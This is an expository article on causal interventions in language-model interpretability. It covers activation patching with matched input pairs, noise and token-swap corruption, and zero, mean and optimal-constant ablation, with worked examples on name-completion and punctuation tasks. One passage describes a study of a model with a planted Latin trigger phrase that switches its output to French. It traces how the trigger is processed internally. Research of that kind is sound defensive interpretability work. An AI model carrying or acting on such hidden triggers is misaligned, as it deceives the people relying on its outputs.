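# Causal interventions on model internals without matched input pairs

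## What an intervention measures and what a matched pair supplies

In a causal intervention on a neural network, a researcher overwrites a value inside the network while it runs and records how the output changes. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Many earlier methods looked for correlations. A researcher would train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the network's internal values. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that a representation may hold such information by coincidence, without the network using it. Overwriting the value and observing the output tests whether the network uses the information.

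The experiment needs a new value to write in, and the result depends heavily on where that value comes from. The cleanest source is a second input that differs from the first in only one respect; the two form a matched pair. For much ordinary text, nobody can write such a second input, so researchers use zeros, averages, values from unrelated inputs or values they construct themselves. To judge those substitutes, we need to know what the matched pair contributes.

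### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, several attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running vector that researchers call the residual stream:

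residual stream after layer *i* = residual stream after layer *i* − 1 + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its MLP

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the experiments below, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

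An activation is an intermediate value that the model computes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for the vector at one layer and one token position, but most authors also use it for the output of a single head, MLP or neuron. Here, a component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can overwrite. It may be a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a learned feature, a direction in activation space, or an edge, which is a connection that carries one component's output into another.

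Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define overwriting precisely. The model computes everything up to component A as usual, the researcher sets A to some value *a*, and the model computes everything after A from the altered inputs. M(x; A ← a) denotes the resulting output on input x. Since later layers take the whole residual stream as input, a change to one early head can reach every later component. Overwriting an edge is more targeted, because only one receiving component gets the new value and the others still get the original.

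### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

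Let x stand for no treatment and x′ for treatment. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes under x, and Y(x, Z(x)) is the patient's outcome. Pearl's definitions, averaged over patients in practice, are these:

- The total effect is Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x)). The patient gets the drug, and the aspirin follows as it would.
- The natural direct effect is Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x)). The patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as without it.
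- The natural indirect effect is Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x)). The patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have prompted.

Robins and Greenland defined the direct effect in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015). Pearl later called it the "natural" direct effect.

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a nonlinear system they may not, as one of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin, which does nothing alone. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect of the drug is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the drug fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because aspirin fails without the drug. But taking aspirin away from a treated patient undoes the recovery,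 an indirect effect of −1. Whether the mediator seems to matter can therefore depend on the direction of the experiment. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from x to x′ always equals the direct effect of going from x to x′ minus the indirect effect of going from x′ back to x, which here is 0 − (−1) = 1.

In medicine these quantities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But a researcher can run the same neural network on the same input under any intervention, as Vig and colleagues point out. They brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14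 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man" instead.

In related experiments on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total, which surprised the researchers because the system is so non-linear. This result applies to the models and prompts they tested and, as Pearl's example of the patient shows, need not hold for others.

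For a component A, an output measure m, and a change of input from x to x′, the indirect effect is

IE = m(M(x; A ← A(x′))) − m(M(x)).

The experimenter runs the model on x, sets A to the value it takes on x′, and records the change in the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the quantity with the opposite sign and allows any alternative value in place of A(x′). A zero or an average fits this formula but not Pearl's definition, in which the mediator takes the value that an actual change in the cause would give it. Setting A to zero is still an intervention and still has an effect, but the effect is no longer the share of some input change that passes through A.

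### One matched pair, in both directions

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a name-completion task from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the right continuation is "John", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, count IOI among the most studied tasks in the field. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*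 (2026) attributes IOI's continued use to its single-token answers, which are easy to score, and to a template that varies along dimensions the experimenter controls.

A matched partner for the prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to". Only the names differ, and if each name is a single token, the two prompts line up position by position. No name occurs twice in the partner, so it no longer has a single correct answer. The first prompt is called the clean prompt and its partner the corrupted prompt. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt while setting a component to the value it took on the other. It is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing.

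Corrupting a clean run, or "noising", goes as follows for a single attention head:

1. Run the model on the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence and save the head's output at every token position.
2. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence, and overwrite the head's output at each position with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" with that of the untouched clean run.

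If the logit difference collapses, the model needed what the head was supplying. Restoring a corrupted run, or "denoising", swaps the roles: the researcher saves the head's output on the clean prompt and writes it into a run on the corrupted one. A rise in the logit difference then shows that the head's clean output is enough, by itself, to bring back some of the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale by computing

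(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. If the clean run gave 3.5, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 1.4, the head would have restored 0.4 of the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy circuit to show that noising and denoising can find different components. In the circuit, component C produces the output from components A and B. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds A, B and C. Restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back while B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of the two, noising finds only C, because the intact input is enough, and denoising finds all three. Pearl's patient, whose drug and aspirin work only together, is an example of the first case.

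Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), labels the two modes this way. It adds a third mode, which replaces the activation with zeros, for use when no contrasting pair is available.

### What the pair supplies

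A matched pair determines which information changes, holds the rest of the input constant, and provides a replacement value that the model actually produces.

Control over the changing information comes from the choice of partner. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of an IOI sentence, each of which traces something different. Applied to the Mary and John prompt, four of them look like this:

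| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | The indirect object becomes Mary, who stands first | Value and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … John | The indirect object becomes Mary, still in second place | Value of the indirect object, without its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Detection of the repeated name |
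| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and the repetition | All the components that matter for the task |

Wang and colleagues used this kind of control to study heads in GPT-2 small that detect when a name has occurred before and pass a signal to later heads. The signal could carry the name or the position where it first appeared. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the later heads directly. Using sentences with a different name in the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much, so the researchers could conclude that the heads transmit position. Setting the heads' outputs to zero would have shown that they matter, but not what they transmit.

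Holding the rest constant matters because an activation usually encodes many pieces of information at once. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the sentence is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Removing an activation outright harms the model's performance if any of these was relevant. Substituting values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while values from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark. This control also limits what an experiment can find. A pair that contrasts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any component that responds only to the answer being a country, since that component behaves the same way on both prompts.

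The replacement value is also one that the model has computed on an intelligible sentence. Zhang and Nanda choose corrupted sentences that are valid IOI sentences, so the corrupted prompts follow the same distribution as the clean ones. In the table's first row, for example, the second "Mary" becomes "John". After the patch, however, one component's value comes from one sentence and its neighbours' values come from another. Li and Janson observe that the values of the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the model would never produce by itself. Using a partner sentence that shares most of its tokens with the original keeps this mismatch small but doesn't eliminate it.

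All three benefits require a partner sentence, which is easy to write for a template with names in it but much harder for most text.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries its information about the current input. The baseline is the replacement value, or the distribution that value comes from. Noising with the corrupted member of a matched pair is one kind of ablation, called paired ablation.

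Researchers ablate single components to find out which ones matter, and they ablate many at once to test whether a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's components or edges, carries out a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. In outline, some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

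Faithfulness is the degree to which the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads that did not belong to their circuit, at the token positions where they did not belong to it, and compared the average logit difference with the full model's 3.56. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. Arad and colleagues use a normalised version,

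faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅)),

in which m is again a logit difference and m(∅) is its value with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same result as the whole model.

A circuit's score depends on the baseline values given to the components outside it. Wang and colleagues set those components to their average values over sentences with three unrelated names, while Arad and colleagues set them to their values on one specific partner input. The same 26 heads could score differently under the two procedures.

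### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson distinguish total ablations, in which the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input x, from partial ablations, in which it may depend on x. In a total ablation, the replacement value can be, for example, a constant or the component's activation on another input drawn independently of x.

Paired ablation removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. The Alice, Bob and Carol sentence was written to match the Mary and John sentence, with the same grammar, store and apple. If a head carries the information that someone is giving something and a name comes next, it will still carry it after the patch. The design keeps this shared information intact on purpose, to study how the model chooses between John and Mary. But the patch removes too little to show what the model could do without the head altogether,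 and for that question the effect may understate the head's importance.

### Deletion and spoofing

A drop in performance after an ablation may not mean that the component held useful information. Li and Janson distinguish two causes of the drop. Deletion removes true information, so later layers no longer receive what the component's activation carried about x. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. The new value may lead the model to treat x as some other input x′, or it may contradict the information from the untouched components, so that later layers receive a mixture unlike anything in training.

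Their example uses two inputs, x and x′. A classifier relies entirely on component A to tell them apart, and it outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the ablated model gives to its original answer.

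Suppose an ablation only removes the information A carries about the input. A sensible output would then be (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of −log 0.5 = log 2, about 0.69. Now suppose the researcher runs the model on x but replaces the value of A with its value from x′. The model outputs (0, 1), which assigns probability 0 to the correct answer for x, so the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the true information in A, so the whole difference in loss comes from the false information that the second one inserts.

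A matched pair does not rule out spoofing either. If the partner of the Mary and John prompt is the version in which John does the giving, the patched activation carries positive evidence for "Mary", and the experiment measures the combined effect of removing support for "John" and adding support for "Mary". The version with three new names comes closer to pure deletion, since it favours neither John nor Mary. Even then, a head that copies names may write "Alice" into the clean run. The logit difference between John and Mary would not capture this, but a comparison of the full output distributions would. The shared tokens do reduce contradiction between the patched component and its surroundings, and Li and Janson regard this as the main reason paired ablation is popular.

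The example suggests that an experimenter without a pair could look for a replacement value that makes the model output (0.5, 0.5), but such a value may not exist. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible setting of a component might convey at least weak information about the input. In their two-input case, A only takes the values A(x) and A(x′), and training did not determine what the model should output for a third value.

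## Deciding whether a pair can be built, and corrupting the input when it cannot

Before turning to a substitute, a researcher needs to know whether a matched pair exists for the behaviour in question. A usable partner input passes three tests:

1. The two inputs have the same number of tokens, and tokens that play the same role stand at the same position. Patching copies an activation from one position to the same position in the other run, so a shift of one word puts every later activation in the wrong place.
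2. Only the variable under study differs.
3. The output changes in a known way: the model gives one answer to the clean input and a different, predictable answer to its partner.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, apply all three strictly. They study how two vision-language models, which take images and text together, read the value of one bar in a chart. Each partner chart changes one factor, such as the bar's height by exactly one axis tick. When they change a name in the question instead, the new name must take up the same number of tokens at the same positions. They keep a pair only if both models answer both members correctly and the two correct answers differ. After a change of bar height or legend, each model read both charts correctly in about 95% of pairs, but after a change of axis scale this fell to 72% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85% for InternVL3.5-8B. Because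 of this filter, the findings cover only examples the models already get right.

### Where pairs fail

Li and Janson give three kinds of task for which aligned partners may not exist. The first involves modifiers, as in "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word moves everything after it one place along, so a patch would write the activation for "a" over the one for "city", and the activation for "city" over the one for "in". The second involves the order of instructions. "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" and its reverse share nearly all their words, but at different positions. The third involves misspelling, which can split a word into more tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had the same limit. It damaged prompts in four ways, and could use patching for replaced words and misspellings only when the token count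 stayed the same, and not at all for dropped words or added distracting ones.

Misalignment may hurt performance even when the misplaced words are irrelevant to the task. Li and Janson compare IOI with Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. Their Greater-Than prompts all share one template, while their IOI prompts come from several. Replacing activations with those from another randomly drawn prompt hurts performance relatively little on Greater-Than and a lot on IOI, where nearly every position may hold a different word. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports misalignment as an explanation but doesn't isolate its effect.

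Free text is harder still to align, even when it comes in pairs. Reward model data pair a preferred answer with a dispreferred answer to the same prompt, and *reward-lens* patches activations directly between the two. The gap between their scores gives a known change in output, but the answers can differ in length and in most of their words, so nobody can tell which difference a patch has transferred.

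The output is harder to measure when answers span several tokens. Niu and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer and compare the two totals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead lists the permitted answers in the prompt, so that the next token differs between the two members of a pair. Listing the answers can change the mechanism under study. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without a list of options. Patching the activations at the question's tokens had no effect at any layer when they asked an open question about an object's name, but it had a substantial effect at several layers when they listed the options.

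Some behaviours, such as writing a free continuation, have no natural opposite that a second input could elicit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead pads the prompt to the length of the model's own response, then patches activations from the padded run into a run on the response. This matches the lengths without requiring anyone to define an opposite, but the padding removes everything the response contained at once.

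In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) hold the response fixed instead. They give a model an ethical dilemma, with or without a suggestion that its author is in the wrong, and run the same response after each version. The prompts differ in length, but the response tokens correspond one to one, so the researchers can compare the predicted next-token distributions at every point in the response. Reading the responses alone would miss much of the suggestion's influence. It lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet the researchers found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses. Fixing the response makes the change in output measurable for open-ended behaviour, though it does not align the prompts themselves.

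Finally, some variables cannot change without others changing too. To reverse "left" and "right" in photographs, Salazar and colleagues mirror the image, which also reverses the position of everything else in it.

### A running example: question mark or full stop

One small task shows how these difficulties combine and how each substitute would be set up. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a study of pruning, tests whether a small language model ends ordinary sentences from its training stories with a question mark or a full stop. The sentences include "why do you want that key" and "that is why I want the key". The study keeps a sentence only if the model gives the correct mark a probability above 0.3, and above 0.8 when only the two marks are considered.

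Let d be the logit of "?" minus the logit of ".". When only the two marks compete, the probability of a question mark is

P("?") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

so the 0.8 threshold requires d above log 4, about 1.39, for a question, and below −1.39 for a statement. The output is one token with two possible values, and the model has a clear preference on both sentences. The task therefore meets the requirement of a known change in output. The trouble lies in the inputs, as a few candidate partners show (counting each word as one token):

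| Sentence | Candidate partner | Where they differ | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| why do you want that key | that is why I want the key | Every position, plus one extra word | Word order, pronoun, article and more |
| why do you want that key | I know you want that key | First two words | "why do" becomes "I know" |
| that is why I want the key | is that why I want the key | First two words | Order of "that" and "is" |

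The two original sentences make a poor pair, but someone can write a better partner for each by hand. Both handwritten pairs are usable if the model's preference flips as expected, but they isolate different things. The pair in the last row contrasts two word orders, and both of its sentences contain "why", so comparing them will miss any component that responds to the presence of that word. The pair above it changes the question word and the auxiliary verb together. Several cues in the text mark a sentence as a question, and each pair tests some of them. Each ordinary sentence also needs its own trick for building a partner, and longer sentences may have no partner of equal length. A researcher who wants results for the whole dataset therefore has to corrupt the input in a way that works for every sentence.

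### Noise on the token embeddings

Causal tracing, in the narrow sense of the term, damages the input with random noise. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt, save its activations, and record the probability of "Paris".
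2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component to its saved value, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Adding noise to the subject's embeddings requires no partner sentence and keeps the prompt the same length. The noise only partly removes the subject's identity, because the original embedding remains in the sum, so Li and Janson count it as a partial ablation. Choosing the strength of the noise is a matter of judgement. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tried noise factors from 0.1 to 30 on the image embeddings of a vision-language model and settled on 5, because too little noise makes patching trivial and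 too much makes restoration impossible.

Noise also disturbs components unrelated to the removed information. Zhang and Nanda found that, on clean prompts, the IOI heads that copy a name to the output place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After noise on the repeated name, these heads place 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When the researchers instead replaced the repeated name with the other name, the heads attended as sharply as before, but to the previously incorrect name. Restoring the heads that steer this attention recovered the whole logit difference after the swap (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 after noise. The effect of restoring a component depends on the rest of the network, which the noise may still be disturbing.

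Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for an odd result in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a nine-token Latin phrase in the training data that switches the output from English to French. After the researchers added noise to the phrase, restoring most of the middle MLP layers one at a time made French less likely, by 5 to 20% of the total effect. They attribute these negative values to the mismatch between one clean activation and its noisy surroundings, rather than concluding that the layers suppress French.

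Recent papers still use noise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies it to a whole passage of ordinary prose, an analyst's presentation, for which no aligned substitute is available, and averages over 10 draws. It computes recovery scores by dividing by the damage the noise did, so it trims extreme values to limit the influence of cases with almost no damage. For the same reason, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) leaves out facts to which the intact model gives a probability below 0.1. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) requires single-token answers and a sufficient gap between the clean and noisy runs.

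Where causal tracing locates a fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third phrasing. These three prompts are only an illustration, but they are a reason not to assign a fact to a layer based on a single sentence.

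In the punctuation task, noise would work on every sentence, but the experimenter still has to choose which tokens to corrupt, and a question has no obvious target like the subject of a fact. In "why do you want that key", the natural targets are "why" and "do", yet "why" also occurs in the statement "that is why I want the key". The choice of tokens affected the results of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, where corrupting the repeated name missed at least two of the three heads that copy the answer to the output, while corrupting the first mention of each name found all three under most settings.

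### Swapping in another token

The simplest alternative to noise is to replace the key tokens with other real ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". If the new tokens fit and lead to a definite new answer, the original and edited inputs form a matched pair. The swap replaces one landmark's identity with another's and leaves the sentence intelligible.

Zhang and Nanda compared swaps with noise in 2023. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly visible under swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise. On simple addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, effects were instead up to four times as concentrated under swaps. On Greater-Than,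 the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads, and those found with swaps agreed better with earlier studies of the task. Neither method gave consistently higher peaks, so peak height would not settle the choice between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible because a swapped prompt resembles the model's training data, and noise when tokens cannot line up or no analogous token exists.

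*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) applies the idea to images. It pairs photographs from datasets that record the subjects, verbs and objects shown, and allows some variation in the background.

A swap can also remove a relation without replacing it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies prompts that teach a task by example, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" for antonyms. Its corrupted version is "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". This prompt keeps the format but not the antonym rule, and it has no correct answer of its own.

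Not every plausible swap removes the information. In the punctuation task, replacing "why" with "when" still leaves a question, so the output would give no contrast to trace. The Latin phrase that Kulumba and colleagues study has three words of three tokens each, and every order of the words except the complete reversal still produced French at least 96% of the time. Because shuffling whole words would have left the trigger almost intact, the researchers made their control prompts by shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries. Running the corrupted input by itself before patching is a useful check that the behaviour has gone.

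### A trained constant in place of the subject

Li and Janson (2024) follow the causal tracing procedure, but instead of adding noise to the subject's token embeddings, they overwrite them with a constant vector trained by gradient descent to do as little damage as possible. Every prompt gets the same vector, so it carries no information about the particular subject. Overwriting the embeddings this way removes more information than adding noise does. On their test prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6% with intact input, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant vector.

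They score a component by the share of the lost probability that it restores.

| Attention layers restored at the last token, five at a time | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effect of any window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The highest effect corresponds to roughly 3.7 percentage points of probability under noise and 9.3 under the constant. The constant locates the effect more clearly, with a strong effect in layers 30 to 34 and almost none in the middle. It can also show the effects of single layers. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each restored more than 8% at the last token.

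The higher peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training minimises the loss remaining after restoration, which raises the measured effect. The low values in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because the training would tend to raise them too. But the experiment has no independent record of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, so it can't show that the sharper result is more accurate.

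The constant vector also erases any other information in the subject tokens, such as whether they name a building or a person, unless it happens to preserve what the subjects have in common. Training the vector requires prompts with known answers. For the punctuation task, a researcher would train one vector on many questions and statements, overwrite the suspected cue words with it, and restore components one by one while tracking d.

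### When corruption brings a backup into play

Both comparisons used models from 2021 or earlier. In a newer comparison, Salazar and colleagues found that a corrupted input and a matched pair can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In Qwen3-VL-4B, information about an image can reach the final token directly from the image tokens or indirectly through the question tokens. The researchers tested the indirect route on object recognition in two ways.

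In the paired version, they ran the model on one image and overwrote the question-token activations at all layers with those from an image of a different object. The answer followed the patched activations in none of the synthetic examples and 3.3% of the natural ones, so the model seemed not to use the indirect route. In the corrupted version, they ran the model on an image of random noise and patched in the question-token activations from the original image. The model named the object correctly in 100% of the synthetic examples and 81.9% of the natural ones.

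The question tokens evidently contain enough information to identify the object, but the model relies on the image tokens while those are intact. Salazar and colleagues conclude that noise can reveal what a model could do instead of what it normally does. But the two tests may give different results because the corrupted test removes a working source of information that the paired test leaves in place, rather than because of the noise itself. Noising and denoising differ in the same way in a toy circuit where either of two inputs is enough. Whatever the cause, restoring a corrupted run does not establish that the model normally uses the restored route.

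### Counterfactual text from a language model

A language model can also write the partner. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a single model to label a text, edit it as little as possible so that the label should flip, and classify the edited text. In one variant, the model first names the parts of the text that justify the original label, then edits them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite requests like those a network operator might give to an AI agent, changing one or more of four settings and keeping the rest. Rule-based checks then confirmed that the intended settings could be read back from the text, and the researchers discarded ambiguous requests, which left 300 pairs.

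Neither study uses its texts for patching, but both procedures would suit it. They produce ordinary language, which avoids the strange embeddings that noise and trained constants create. However, the editor may flip a label by changing the topic or tone along with the intended variable. Reclassifying the edited text confirms that the label has changed, but not that only one thing in the input has changed. GPT-4's edits came with a list of settings that a program could check, but most free text has no such list. Neither procedure guarantees a fixed token count.

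For the punctuation task, a researcher could have a language model rewrite "why do you want that key" as several statements, each with as few edits as possible. The researcher would then run the small model under study on all of them and keep only those with the right token count and d below −1.39. Sentences with no qualifying rewrite would be dropped. These are likely to be the longer and more complicated ones, so the remaining pairs would represent the easy part of the data.

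## Replacing an activation with a constant: zero, the mean and the optimal value

A researcher who cannot find a good way to alter the input can instead overwrite a component's activation with the same fixed value for every input. This works on any dataset because it doesn't require writing a partner sentence, matching token counts or choosing words to corrupt. The usual constants are zero, the component's mean activation, and the value that damages the output least. All three are total ablations, but they differ in how much false information they insert.

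The punctuation task gives a small example, with invented numbers. Suppose a component A at the last token takes the value 10 on every statement and 14 on every question, and later layers compute

d = 2(A − 12),

where d is again the logit of "?" minus the logit of ".". Statements then get d = −4 and questions d = 4. Suppose also that the dataset holds three statements for every question, so that the mean of A is (3 × 10 + 14)/4 = 11. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ablated model's output from the original output, averaged over the dataset. It is zero for the untouched model.

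| Value written into A | d | P("?") on every sentence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.13 |
| 11 (the mean) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 11.47 (the optimal constant) | −1.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Without A, the model cannot distinguish questions from statements, so the sensible output is its average probability of a question mark over the dataset, 0.26. Replacing A with the optimal constant produces this output, and the mean comes fairly close, but zero makes the model assign a question mark a probability near 0 for every sentence.

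### Zero

Zero ablation computes M(x; A ← 0) and needs no data beyond the inputs under study. It is appealing because heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to removing the component. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this to shrink models. They test the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time and permanently delete those that a task does not need. They can also delete a mean-ablated component if they add a fixed bias to the residual stream in its place. With one or the other kind of ablation, they remove up to 82.77% of the parameters.

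But deleting a component can disrupt later layers as well as withhold information from them, because training fitted those layers to the component's usual outputs. In the example, A never falls below 10, and later layers subtract 12 from it. When A is set to zero, they still subtract 12. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) warns that zero can be so unusual for a component that it acts as a strong signal itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Its main experiments still use zero ablation, but it repeats them with means over corrupted inputs to check that the findings hold.

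The effect of zero ablation even depends on how the model is written down. Suppose we move the subtraction of 12 from the later layers into component A. A is now −2 on statements and 2 on questions, the later layers compute d = 2A, and every input gets the same output as before. But zero ablation now gives d = 0 instead of −24. We can rewrite a transformer in the same way by adding a fixed vector to one head's output and subtracting it from the bias of the same layer.

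Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, argues that a method for choosing which mechanisms to replace should treat two networks alike if they compute the same function. He criticizes a pruning method that ranks neurons by the variance of their activations. When he rescaled neurons without changing the function, the sets of neurons the method kept overlapped no more than random sets would. Zero ablation also violates this requirement when a component's output shifts by a constant. The mean and the optimal constant satisfy it in that case because they shift by the same amount.

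Training with dropout can make zero a fair choice. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training, so the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson reason that later layers then treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deletion. This is little help with an existing model, since retraining it with dropout produces a different model. Dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes behaviour harder to locate. The reasoning also applies only to the units that were dropped in training. Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered individual values, so a network trained that way may never have run with a head's entire output set to zero.

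### Averaging by position

Mean ablation replaces the component with its average over a reference distribution R:

A ← μ, where μ = E[A(X′)] for inputs X′ drawn from R.

A transformer component has a separate activation at each token position, so mean ablation requires choosing which activations to average. Li and Janson compute the average activation μ_j at each position j over 20,000 prompts, then replace the activation at position j with μ_j. In a templated dataset, where certain positions play certain roles, averaging by position preserves information about those roles.

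They leave the first position alone, whichever constant they use. All their inputs start with the same padding token, and information in these models only flows forward, so the activation there is identical for every input and holds no input-specific information to remove. Overwriting it with zero could still do harm, because attention heads may attend to the first token by default when no other token gives them a strong signal.

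Prompts of unequal length cause a subtler problem. Suppose the longest prompt has 21 tokens and no other prompt is as long. The "average" at position 21 is then that prompt's own activation, so writing it back changes nothing at the position where the model predicts the answer. Even when several prompts reach the late positions, the averages there come from only a few prompts and may still identify those prompts. Li and Janson encountered this problem on IOI and used a single pooled average for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

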